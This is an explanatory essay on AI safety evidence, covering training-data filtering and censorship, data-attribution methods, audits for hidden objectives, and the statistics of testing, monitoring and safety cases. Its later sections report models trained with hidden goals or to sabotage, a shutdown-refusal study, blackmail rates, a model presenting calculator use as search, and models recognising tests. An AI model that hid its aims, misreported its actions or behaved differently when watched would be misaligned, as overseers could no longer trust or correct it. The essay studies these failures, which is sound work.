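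Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. One of these, flagged by a toxicity classifier, described how someone scrapes a wart to check for tiny blood clots. The 88.5% should not be read as the filters' error rate on the web, because the sample deliberately favoured sentences on which the systems disagreed and only two students judged it. However, the base-rate arithmetic does predict a high rate of false alarms.

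A better filter can reduce this harm. The word list flagged 99% of the sentences about Central Americans in the same set, while a classifier that considers the whole sentence flagged 8%. Removing single tokens would at least keep the rest of a page. Classifiers can also be biased, though, and Stranisci and colleagues recommend that developers publish how often a filter flags text about each group. Developers could do this without releasing the corpus.

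### Filters as a tool for censorship

A method that can prevent a model from learning about weapons could also be used to hide a massacre from it. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) argues that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. Filtering is the hardest of these tools to misuse, because it requires control of the training process and a lot of computation. It is also the most thorough, because a model can't report an event it never read about unless later training or the user supplies the information.

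Ball and Hackemann cite 2024 reporting that Chinese AI companies use keyword lists to filter out politically "problematic" information. Censorship can also affect models whose developers never intended it. Studies they cite found that Western models avoid some political subjects when users write in Simplified Chinese, probably because censors had already shaped the available text.

Ball and Hackemann consider two replies to the concern that better filters could help governments censor AI. The first is that governments have other ways to censor it, such as banning foreign models, so better filters may add little to their power. The second is that constitutions and courts restrain censorship in liberal democracies. The second reply depends on courts that can check what a company did, and it doesn't help people who live under the governments most likely to censor. The first is stronger, but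 a ban is public, whereas users may never notice that a subject is missing from a model's training data.

The experiments on dangerous knowledge suggest some limits to this kind of censorship. Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in few documents, so an event that millions of pages mention would be harder to erase than an obscure one. A search tool would also let a censored model read about the event, just as it let the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* use a paper's abstract. A censor who also controlled the search results would face neither problem.

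Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop, but they call for disclosure to independent auditors, tests for suppressed information, and a variety of competing models. Disclosure would change current practice. When *Deep Ignorance* appeared, several leading developers had said that they filtered pretraining data for harmful content, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. Outsiders therefore could not tell a narrow filter for weapons from a much broader one.

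### Harm that screening misses

Filters classify text by its subject, but developers want to remove text because of its effect on the model. The subject is usually a good guide to the effect, which is why the weapons and medicine experiments worked. The clearest exception is subliminal learning, in which lists of numbers pass on a preference for wolves. Studies published in 2026 found that training data could change a model's behaviour even after passing strong screening.

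Better classifiers would help only to a point. Rathi and Radford labelled their data with models far more capable than the ones they were training. A company that trains the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to do the labelling, and its new model may learn from subtleties that an older model missed. Rathi and Radford also warn that large enough models could pick up a dangerous ability from the few documents that slip through the filter, which would reverse the trend they found in small models.

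Like Chen and colleagues, they suggest a different kind of filter, which would remove documents that measurably contribute to a harmful ability, whatever the documents are about. To build one, developers would need a reliable way to trace what a model does back to the text it learned from.

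## Tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data

Data attribution means working out which training documents are responsible for something a model does. A reliable method would let developers filter documents by their effect, and look up where a fault came from once someone had noticed it. People use the term for three different questions:

- Which documents contain this text?
- Which documents caused this output, in the sense that training on them made it more probable?
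- Which documents would change the output if developers removed them and trained the model again?

Different ways of tracing a model's behaviour to its training data can give very different answers. Suppose a thousand web pages give the year Seattle's Space Needle opened, and a model states it correctly. A text search finds only the pages that share the model's wording, though the model also learned the year from many of the others. Removing any one page from the training data would change almost nothing, because the other 999 give the same year.

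### Searching for matching text

OLMoTrace, a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches a model's training data for text that matches the model's answer. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, it searches the data from every training stage, a total of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). Tracing an average answer of 458 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds.

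The search is fast because it uses an index built in advance, which lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. To find a phrase, the software repeatedly halves the part of the list left to search, so 4.6 trillion entries take only about 42 halvings. OLMoTrace looks for the longest runs of tokens that the answer shares with the data, keeps the most distinctive ones, and shows up to ten documents for each.

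In one example, the model's statement that "the space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair" appeared word for word in the training data, and the user could open the page and decide whether to trust it. In another, a line of arithmetic from the model's correct answer to a competition problem appeared in the post-training data.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating these matches as causes. The model may have learned a fact from pages that phrase it differently, and it could produce a common phrase without having seen any particular page. Matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did, because every new name broke the match.

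### Influence functions

To estimate what caused an output, researchers often use influence functions, a technique from 1970s statistics. The score of a training document is

−∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train).

L(test) is the model's loss on the output in question, and L(train) is its loss on the document. ∇ stands for a gradient, a list that gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. H, the Hessian, is a table of how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. H⁻¹ adjusts one of the two gradients, and the raised T means that the result is multiplied entry by entry with the other gradient and the products are added up.

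The formula follows from three steps:

1. Assume that training has reached a minimum of the average loss, where its gradient is zero.
2. Give one document a little extra weight, ε. Its gradient pushes the parameters until the curvature of the average loss pushes back equally hard. The parameters therefore move by −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(train).
3. Multiply that movement by ∇L(test) to get the change in the test loss, which is ε times the score.

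A negative score means that the document made the output more probable. Removing one of n documents corresponds to setting ε to −1/n.

Suppose a model has two parameters and is trained on 1,000 documents. The test gradient is (1, 1), and the loss has a curvature of 4 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second.

| Document | Gradient | Score without H | Score with H | Change in test loss if removed |
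|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | −2 | −0.5 | +0.0005 |
| B | (0, 1.5) | −1.5 | −3 | +0.003 |
| C | (−1, 0) | +1 | +0.25 | −0.00025 |

A has the largest gradient, but it acts on a parameter that the rest of the data tightly constrains. B acts on a parameter that the rest of the data barely constrains, so it has six times as much influence as A. C made the output less probable.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 64 billion billion entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. The crudest approximation leaves H out, which would rank A above B in this example. A better one, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of H from much smaller tables. A deeper problem, which Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence*, is that developers rarely train large models all the way to a minimum, so the first step of the derivation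 is usually false.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters. The previous record was a vision model with 300 million. They looked for the pretraining text behind an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages only shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". In the largest model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which the ship's computer, Hal, seems lonely and asks why its crew must leave. Another influential passage described a man close to death in a desert.

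This is weak evidence for the suspicion that a model facing shutdown draws on fiction. The team searched only part of the corpus and checked their scores against a calculation that describes small changes around the finished model, rather than against retraining.

### Searching a whole corpus

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched all 365 million passages (160 billion tokens) of C4, the corpus on which they had trained their 8-billion-parameter model. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers and stores the results for later searches in an index, which took up 87 terabytes. At the same size per document, an index of OLMo 3's pretraining corpus would take up about 920 terabytes, which a large company could afford.

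TrackStar's top ten passages included one that stated the fact for 51.5% of 5,415 factual prompts, compared with 84.5% for BM25, a search formula from the 1990s that scores shared words. But one extra training step on a passage retrieved by TrackStar raised the model's probability of giving the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for a passage retrieved by BM25.

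The passages that most affect a model's answer often don't state the fact in question. When a prompt asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the passage that TrackStar ranked as most influential was about a different man called Alemayehu. The model may have guessed an Ethiopian city because the name is Ethiopian.

Chang and colleagues could not feasibly pretrain the model again for each test, so they used an extra step at the end of training, which is a poor substitute for leaving a passage out from the start.

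### Removing data and training again

Researchers who do retrain use small models. *GRASP* (2026), for instance, mainly used one with 50 million parameters. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting data, which is a reason for caution about the scores.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, removed the sentences with a chosen property, and trained again to confirm that the model had learned the property from them. They then checked whether influence functions pointed to those sentences. With the best method, 30% to 86% of the top ten sentences had the property for four points of grammar, and at most 35% did for facts. Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

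The team deleted from a Wikipedia corpus the sentences that named both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that named only one. After retraining, the model's accuracy on 3,221 facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. It lost 261 facts, about two-fifths of those the original had learned, but it answered some other questions correctly for the first time. With Warsaw gone from the corpus, for example, Warsaw was no longer a competing answer when the model was asked for the capital of the Czech Republic, which is Prague. The deletions also missed some wordings of the facts, and a model can guess many facts from related ones.

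Repetition also makes tracing harder. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on documents stating invented facts, which it could not have learned elsewhere. A method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when one document stated each fact, but fewer than 10% of the right documents when 50 did. The rate for another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%.

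Part of this fault is easy to repair. If the model already gives a token a probability of p, the usual loss multiplies that token's gradient by 1 − p. A token with a probability of 0.99 therefore counts for a hundredth as much as it otherwise would, even if it is the word that states the fact. Yu and colleagues switched to a loss without this factor and tested it on a separate set of facts. When they removed the documents TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, accuracy dropped by 40% with the new loss, compared with 8% with the usual one.

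Other errors come from the training run itself. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained models of 86 and 152 million parameters on web text and arithmetic. They predicted the effects of removing data with a method that follows a document's effect through every later training step, then measured the actual effects by retraining. Over a full run of the smaller model, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was only about 0.2. Over 100-step windows in the larger model, it was between 0.86 and 0.99.

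Even those accurate rankings of individual blocks of text did not carry over to runs with a different random seed or other settings, though patterns across whole categories did. When the team deleted all the worked examples from part of the training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same amount at random. A developer could learn from this that worked examples teach arithmetic, but could not use the rankings to tell which page caused a behaviour in the next model.

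### Persona vectors

A less compute-intensive approach is to examine how a document affects a model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. A persona vector is a direction among these activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. According to Lambert, an automatic process can extract one from just a written description of the trait.

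To screen a training example, developers compare the activations for its answer with those for the answer the model would have given by itself:

score = v · (a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)),

where v is the persona vector and a stands for the activations. Suppose the training answer measures 3.1 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own answer 0.4. The score is 2.7, a warning that training on this example will probably make the model more sycophantic. If the model would have flattered the user anyway, the score is near zero, because the example has little left to teach.

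*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) compared this score with influence functions and with a shortcut that skips the model's own answer. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with the full score, 57 with the shortcut and 1,161 with influence functions, not counting the time needed to approximate H. If pretraining documents took no longer to score than these examples, the shortcut could score OLMo 3's pretraining corpus in about seven years on one machine, or in under three days on a thousand.

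On a real set of chat conversations, the shortcut worked very well. Fine-tuning on all the data raised a model's score for "evil" answers, on a scale of 0 to 100, from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on the safest-looking 5% raised it only to 0.8, and the model followed instructions just as well. But the shortcut sometimes failed entirely to identify harmful examples when they were mistakes in school mathematics, which don't look evil even if training on thousands of them affects how a model behaves elsewhere. Influence functions were more reliable on this data.

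Unlike influence functions, this screening can run before any training on the data, so it comes close to filtering documents by their effect on the model. However, someone must first name the trait to screen for.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then tested whether teams who hadn't been told the objective could discover it by investigating the model. The teams' access to the model and its training data affected whether they succeeded.

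*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* later gave the task to AI agents. Their success depended on tools for examining the model's internal activity and a search engine that searched the training data by meaning. The search may have been unusually helpful in this exercise, because when a developer plants an objective using documents that describe it, an investigator can find those descriptions in the data. A tendency that emerged from millions of ordinary pages would leave no such description.

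*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger version with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses. At least one guess was right 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone, and 58.0% with the best tool, which generated varied openings for the model to continue. Models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it were easier to expose than those that had learned it from example conversations. None of the 13 sets of tools included a search of the training data, so the results don't measure how much such a search would have helped.

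Anthropic has since reused an earlier auditing game to test a technique that translates a model's activations into words. The game's target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a single hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. *Natural language autoencoders* describes the test. Anthropic also used the technique in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026).

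In another follow-up, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic but did not train them to hide it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and did not flag either of two harmless models. This is reassuring about open sabotage, but a model that conceals its aims would be a harder test.

### Where tracing stops

Outside these auditing exercises, tracing starts from an output, trait or ability that a person already has in mind. If a user stumbled on the phrase that triggers gibberish in a model trained on the 250 poisoned documents, a text index like OLMoTrace's could find all 250 within seconds. Until then, developers would have to find the behaviour by testing the model.

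A known behaviour may also have too many sources to trace. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread over many passages, and no handful accounted for most of it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) studied induction heads, the parts of a model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. In models of up to 160 million parameters, removing high-influence samples, up to 10% of the training data, delayed the formation of these heads, while removing random samples had little effect. But the heads still formed and eventually became about as strong as before. If a harmful ability developed in the same way, removing its most influential sources would only postpone it.

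The top 10% of samples accounted for at most half of the total influence on these heads. In a corpus the size of OLMo 3's, 10% would be 387 million documents, too many for anyone to read.

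## What tests of a finished model can establish

Developers can test a finished model without knowing which documents shaped it. They give it prompts, judge its outputs and count the failures. If they draw the prompts at random from a specified distribution and decide in advance what counts as a failure, the count can support a probabilistic assurance, which is a claim, with stated confidence, that the failure rate on that distribution is below a stated bound.

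Tests of a finished model can support a claim such as "With 95% confidence, the model gives dangerous medical instructions in fewer than 3 in 10,000 conversations like last month's." This claim specifies a failure (dangerous medical instructions), a bound on its rate (3 in 10,000), a confidence level (95%), and a distribution (conversations like last month's). The confidence level describes the method used to set the bound. If developers applied that method to many models, the bound would be too low for at most about 5% of them. Nobody could check a slogan such as "99.97% safe", because it doesn't specify a failure or a distribution.

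A guarantee is stronger than a test result because it covers every possible input. For example, a proof can show that a sorting program always returns a sorted list. An expert's estimate that AI has, say, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe is a judgement about a single future event, not a rate measured over many trials. The expert may be right, but running more tests would not automatically narrow the estimate.

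### A perfect score and a billion requests

Suppose a model passes all of 10,000 random tests. By the rule of three, its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. If it handles a billion requests a day, it could still fail as many as 300,000 times a day.

The true number of failures may be far below 300,000 a day, but 10,000 clean tests can't show that. A model that fails once in 100,000 requests would pass all 10,000 tests about 90% of the time, and at a billion requests a day it would then fail 10,000 times daily. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 3 billion clean tests, which is three days of traffic. The uncertainty matters little if the failure is a wrong date, since most people would accept 300,000 of those a day, but nobody should accept that many usable plans for a weapon.

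In 1993, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, described the same limit in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered programs allowed to fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this requirement would fail about once every 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years.

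Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could extrapolate from their progress in fixing faults. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of repair. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would by itself take about 340,000 years.

Language models avoid part of this problem. Butler and Finelli note that testing becomes feasible when a system rarely receives inputs and testers can run it much faster than real time. Developers can likewise run thousands of copies of a model at once. At one cent per test, 3 billion tests would cost $30 million, which a large company could afford. But someone or something has to judge all 3 billion outputs correctly, and developers have to start the count again for each new model. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software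 Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is fairly modest.

### Forecasting from the worst test results

A pass-or-fail test throws away information, because some prompts that a model handles safely come much closer to causing a failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to forecast failures in deployments larger than the test. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, p, the chance that a random output to that prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. The forecast then goes as follows:

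1. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, work out the share of test prompts that scored at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share: ln(share) = aψ + b.
4. The worst of n future prompts should be near the level that only one prompt in n reaches. Set the share to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert the score back to a probability.

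The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. If the worst prompt in 100 causes a failure 0.1% of the time and the worst in 1,000 does so 1% of the time, that factor is two-thirds.

| Prompts (n) | −ln p for the worst prompt | Chance that it causes a failure | Source |
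|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 12.9% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on Claude models, using prompts that sought instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings the figure was 72%, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by several orders of magnitude. Underestimating the risk is the worse error here, and their forecasts did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

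They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and they assumed that future prompts would come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The method also works only if the test results show some sign of the rare failure. If a model produces gibberish only after a planted phrase, and no test prompt contains anything like that phrase, the ten highest scores will show no sign of the problem.

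### Estimating rare outputs from the model itself

Developers can also use their access to the model's internals. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) define low-probability estimation as the problem of estimating how likely a model is to produce an output too rare for random sampling to find, given an exactly specified distribution of inputs. They compared two kinds of method in small transformers. Importance sampling searches for inputs that trigger the output, then corrects the estimate to account for the search. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal scores and uses its tail to estimate the output's probability. Both methods beat random sampling, and importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation.

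Later work found weaknesses in each. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero, which is a serious error if the behaviour is dangerous. The best extrapolation method tended to overestimate. Their own method breaks a rare event into stages. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance, which is easy to measure. This method generally did best when underestimates and overestimates counted equally, but the extrapolation method could do better when underestimates counted for much more. All the models tested had at most four layers.

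Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, looked for rare outputs from ordinary chat models while holding the prompt fixed. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Instruct answered 0.3% of 313 harmful requests harmfully when limited to its single most likely answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 17.9% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74.0%.

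Sampling 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of computation, so the team made a less safe version of each model by altering its activations, and sampled from that version instead. They then reweighted the results:

estimated rate = average of h(x) · p(x)/q(x).

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model gives that answer, and q(x) is the probability that the altered model gives it. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each of those 100 is 2,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. Each harmful answer then counts as 1/2,000, and the estimate is (100 × 1/2,000)/500, or one in 10,000. If the team had drawn 500 answers from the original model instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

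The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, report a thirtyfold reduction in samples on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, also using a less safe variant. Both methods work best when the less safe variant fails in the ways the original would. If the original has a peculiar failure that the variant rarely produces, a few hundred samples may miss it, and the estimate will be too low.

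### Tests built from real conversations

These methods estimate a rate for whatever prompts the developer supplies, and a bound for artificial prompts may not apply to real ones. OpenAI therefore builds tests from its own traffic. It first called these tests production evaluations, and it calls the latest version deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method. The team takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader looks for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new ones. After release, the team runs the same graders on real traffic to check the forecasts.

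OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tests forecasts from simulated deployment on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI fixed forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the outcomes, though it revised them once after the release. Across the releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

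The simulation did less well against the simple forecast that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, it beat that forecast in 11 of 20 categories and was no better on average. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which they can fix, rather than to changes in what users asked.

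Coding agents are harder to simulate because their tools change files and contact other systems. The team had another model invent the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and past tool results. When a GPT-5.4 judge was asked to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The GPT-5.4 study also gives a rare example of a published bound with stated assumptions. The team audited about 700,000 real replies, found no new kind of misaligned behaviour, and concluded that any kind they had missed occurred in at most 0.00286% of replies. This bound is looser than the 0.0004% given by the rule of three because the team assumed only that the audit would detect a behaviour once it had appeared ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown behaviours. A behaviour with a rate of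 0.00286% would appear 20 times in the sample on average, and would have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. For ten such behaviours, the total chance of error is at most 5%.

At a billion replies a day, that bound would still allow 28,600 cases of an unknown behaviour each day. It also covers only the traffic in the study, which excluded business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. There is also little evidence that the audit detects new behaviours. The main example is calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour that the audit would have caught before the release of GPT-5.1.

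### Looking where failures are likely

Testers who sample real traffic at random spend nearly all their effort on harmless conversations. According to OpenAI, the lowest failure rate its simulation can practically measure is about one in 200,000 messages. Guided sampling can find rarer failures by choosing the conversations most likely to contain them. OpenAI's LASER combines small classifiers with reasoning models to find the most valuable data for safety tests. The classifiers work on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. Pinterest has a similar problem with posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company measures the share of views that go to such posts.

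A guided sample is good for finding failures, but its raw failure rate far overstates how common they are. Suppose a classifier marks 10,000 of a million conversations as suspicious. Reviewers read 1,000 of those and find 100 failures, then read 1,000 of the other 990,000 and find none. The raw failure rate is 100 in 2,000, or 5%. But each suspicious conversation they read represents 10 conversations, while each of the others represents 990. Weighting the results accordingly gives an estimate of 1,000 failures in a million, or 0.1%.

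Even that figure depends heavily on the classifier. Finding no failures in a sample of 1,000 conversations that the classifier had not flagged is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3% among all such conversations, which would mean almost 3,000 more failures. Williams and colleagues suggest using skewed samples with this kind of correction to reach rarer failures, but they did not try it in their study.

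### What a bound takes for granted

A bound from any of these tests rests on four premises:

- The test inputs resemble those in use.
- The judge recognises failures.
- The trials are independent.
- The model behaves in tests as it does in use.

Tests may not predict how a model will behave in use, because small changes in a prompt can have large effects. Angell and colleagues had a model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer from less than one in a million to 19%. The tasks can also differ from those tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff began using a model built for long tasks and found failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents and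 added monitoring before it restored limited use.

A judge that misses half of the failures doubles the upper bound on the failure rate, as an imperfect reader does with a sample of documents. Human rechecks seldom correct for this when failures are rare. Some failures are also hard to detect from the answer alone. Williams and colleagues say that graders often need a model's written reasoning to detect deception, and that future models may reason less legibly.

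Tests are not independent when they are near-copies of one another. Suppose a developer writes 100 scenarios and makes 100 variations of each. If all the variations of a scenario pass or fail together, the 10,000 tests provide no more information than 100, and the bound is 3%. A similar problem affects one result from Angell and colleagues, who forecast the worst risk on "unseen" prompts after randomly dividing 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into two groups. Nearly every request would have had rewordings in both groups, so the accurate forecasts are evidence about new wordings but only weak evidence about new subjects.

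Reusing tests also makes their results less reliable. A developer who adjusts the model after every failure and reruns the same tests will eventually see it pass them all, regardless of how often it fails on new prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a near-zero blackmail rate after training on scenarios that resembled the tests, so that rate may understate how often it would resort to blackmail in unfamiliar scenarios.

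### Models that recognise tests

The most worrying of the four questions is now whether models behave the same way in tests as in real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It identified 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests, which were similar to those OpenAI runs before a release. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests.

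A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted. GPT-5.2 often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, and in tests of ability its reasoning never mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment. Its reasoning did mention this 26.8% of the time in tests for scheming, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. The tendency can also grow during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports a rise from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late checkpoint of one training run.

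Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and it sometimes does. In March 2026, OpenAI researchers wrote that it had already influenced the results of alignment tests. Suppose, pessimistically, that a clean result provides no evidence whenever the model recognises the test. If a model recognises 99% of 10,000 tests, only 100 count, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.03% to 3%. If it recognises 5%, the share of simulated conversations that GPT-5.2 took for tests, 9,500 count and the bound stays at about 0.03%.

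This is the best argument for building tests from real traffic, but such tests can't cover situations that haven't yet appeared in that traffic. A developer who wants to know what a model would do if it had a chance to sabotage research has to invent the situation, and invented situations are the ones that models recognise as tests.

### Monitoring after release

One reply to all these difficulties is that testing can continue after release. The inputs in real use have the right distribution by definition, and there are far more of them than in any test. A fault that occurs once in 10 million requests has a 0.1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests. At a billion requests a day, it occurs 100 times a day, so a monitor that catches half of the cases would probably find it within an hour.

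The base-rate problem applies to monitors as it does to filters. A monitor that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless requests will flag a million of them a day, along with those 50 real failures. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find unknown failures from how users respond to them. This should work well for mistakes that annoy users, but it is less promising for flattery, which users of the April 2025 version of GPT-4o often liked.

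A gradual release limits the damage while evidence accumulates. After n requests without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/n, so the next n requests should bring at most about three failures on average. A developer who doubles the number of requests at each stage and stops at the first failure should therefore not expose users to many more failures than that. This depends on the same premises, especially that someone recognises the first failure when it happens.

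Developers also add safeguards around the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes using alignment tests together with isolated environments, systems that block harmful requests, and monitoring. If a model handles a billion requests a day and fails in 3 of every 10,000, a safeguard that stops 99% of failures reduces them from 300,000 a day to 3,000. But the safeguard may stop a smaller share of the rare failures that testing missed, particularly if its developers trained it on the kinds of failure they already knew. Butler and Finelli made a similar objection to backup software in aircraft. Engineers hoped that separately written programs would fail independently, but no feasible experiment could confirm this at the failure rates they needed.

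In other industries, companies combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power will be hard. When failures are small and reversible, monitoring after release can make up for weak evidence beforehand, because the developer can fix the model after the first few failures. If a single failure could do irreversible harm, the developer would have to rule it out in advance, even at rates far lower than 10,000 clean tests can rule out.
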